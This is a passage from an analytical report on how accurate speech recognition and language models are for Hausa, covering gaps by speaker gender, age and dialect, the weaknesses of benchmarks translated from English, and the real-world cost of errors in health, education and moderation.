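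The only available comparison between male and female Hausa speakers comes from the synthetic-speech experiments, where research models did slightly worse for men, by 1.8 points. This gap may not apply to commercial products. NaijaVoices has more female than male speakers, which could explain some of it. In Common Voice 23.0, men provided 58% of the Hausa clips. Neither dataset is unbalanced enough to make a large gender gap likely.

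FLEURS is much worse because its Hausa test has almost no male speech, so a score on it almost entirely reflects performance on women's speech. The 21.9% that ElevenLabs advertises is therefore not evidence that its software works equally well for men.

**Age.** No Hausa results by age group have been found, but models may serve older people less well because the training data includes few of them. Only 8.4% of NaijaVoices speakers are 30 or older. Older people may speak more slowly, use words that younger people have dropped, or have voices that change with age, and a recogniser trained mainly on people in their twenties has few examples of such speech to learn from. The Hausa part of Common Voice is too small to make up for this.

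**Dialect.** None of these tests gives separate error rates for Hausa from Kano, Sokoto and Niger. Much of the training data with a known origin comes from Kano, so Kano speakers probably get the best results. Educated speakers in Niger also mix Hausa with French. *AfriSwitch* labels each word only as English or not English, so its Hausa results may reveal little about speech in Niamey or Zinder.

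The nearest evidence on accent comes from English. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, found average word error rates of about 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white American speakers. Awobade and colleagues write that recognisers with error rates below 5% on standard English do five to ten times worse on African accents. Many Hausa speakers use English with their phones and banks, so they may meet this problem even if they don't use Hausa software. These figures do not measure the gap between Hausa dialects, but they show that accent can greatly affect accuracy even in the language with the most data.

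*AfriVox-v2* includes recordings with background noise but doesn't compare them with quiet ones. The higher error rates it reports for spontaneous speech could come from noise, hesitation, overlapping voices or unfamiliar words. An experiment could isolate the effect of noise by adding market or traffic noise at several levels to the same Hausa clips and measuring how quickly each system's error rate rises.

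Researchers could already make some of these comparisons with NaijaVoices and TWB Voice, which include details about the speakers. They could run a released recogniser on the recordings and compare its results across groups of speakers, provided its developer had not trained it on the same clips. *AfriSwitch* is less useful for this because its public files do not describe the speakers.

The number of speakers would matter more than the number of clips. If speakers' error rates typically differ from their group's average by about 10 points, the measured gap between two groups would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way with 20 speakers in each group, and about 3 points with 80. In a test with three or four speakers, one person's unusual voice could easily look like a difference between dialects.

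### What the benchmarks miss

Many Hausa tests began as English ones. IrokoBench, a widely used set of tests for 17 African languages, uses questions that people translated from English. This lets researchers compare a model's scores in the two languages directly, because the questions are the same. But translated questions test whether a model understands Hausa words for things that English speakers wanted to ask about, so they would never test whether it knows what dahu is.

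Translation can also introduce errors into the test. *Why Large Language Models Fail for Hausa Educational Content* finds that translating exam questions from English leaves out or distorts parts of them. If a question about photosynthesis loses the word "not", a model that understands the Hausa perfectly will give the wrong answer, and the benchmark will record this as a failure in Hausa.

Questions written for Hausa speakers avoid these problems, but they are harder to score. In *Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?*, Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2024) put 37 questions about Hausa culture to ChatGPT and to native speakers, then compared the answers by the emotions expressed and by two measures of similarity. The comparison can show that ChatGPT's answers about a wedding or a funeral differ from those of Hausa people. But native speakers also disagree with each other, so a different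 answer isn't always a worse one. Current models may also answer differently from the version tested.

Speech tests have a similar limitation. The people recorded for FLEURS read from a clear text. A farmer who calls a helpline chooses words while speaking, and may stop halfway, start again and use the English name of a pesticide. *AfriVox-v2* and *AfriSwitch* are much closer to this kind of speech, but YouTube and podcasts contain many presenters and interview guests, who are used to speaking into a microphone.

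### What errors cost in use

Published evidence of wrong output in Hausa is easy to find, but documented cases of people harmed by it are not. Masakhane African Languages Hub's *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* argues that a health system that is reliable in English but misleading in Hausa applies unequal standards to patients. *Natural Language Processing Technologies for Public Health in Africa*, a research review, links higher error rates to unequal access to technology. Both give reasonable grounds for concern, but neither passage describes a Hausa-speaking patient who received bad advice.

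**Health and farming.** The closest evidence is Sahara-v2's error rate by subject, which in Intron's own test was 18.4% for Hausa health recordings and 13.9% for farming. If errors fell at random, only about 13% of ten-word health questions would be transcribed without error. In practice errors cluster, so the share would be higher. Many errors, such as a misspelled greeting, would also be harmless, but a wrong number of tablets could cause harm.

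These figures are less reliable than they look. Gemini assigned the subject labels, and when people checked a sample in six other African languages, only 42% of the labels were correct. More than half of the "farming" clips could therefore be about something else. The Hausa error rates for all ten subjects are also far below the same system's 28.5% on spontaneous speech, probably because the subject scores come largely from read recordings. A clinic would likely see an error rate above 18% with patients on the phone.

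Numbers and names should be tested separately, because a wrong dose or village name can be serious even if every other word is right. Across all languages, Sahara-v2 had error rates of 20.3% on sentences with numbers and 23.1% on sentences with names. But these rates count errors in the whole sentence, so they don't show how often the numbers and names themselves were wrong.

**Education.** Errors can also build up when one program passes its output to another. A Hausa tutoring service might translate a lesson from English, transcribe a pupil's spoken question and then ask a language model to answer it. If each step worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, all three would succeed only 73% of the time. *Why Large Language Models Fail for Hausa Educational Content* finds that language models persistently fail to repair faulty translations and transcripts of exam material, so a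 developer cannot count on the model to correct mistakes from the first two steps.

**Content moderation.** In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". They released him a few hours later. An Arabic speaker could have corrected the translation in seconds. Hausa moderators can correct similar errors when software flags a post, as long as the platform employs enough of them and gives them time to read it.
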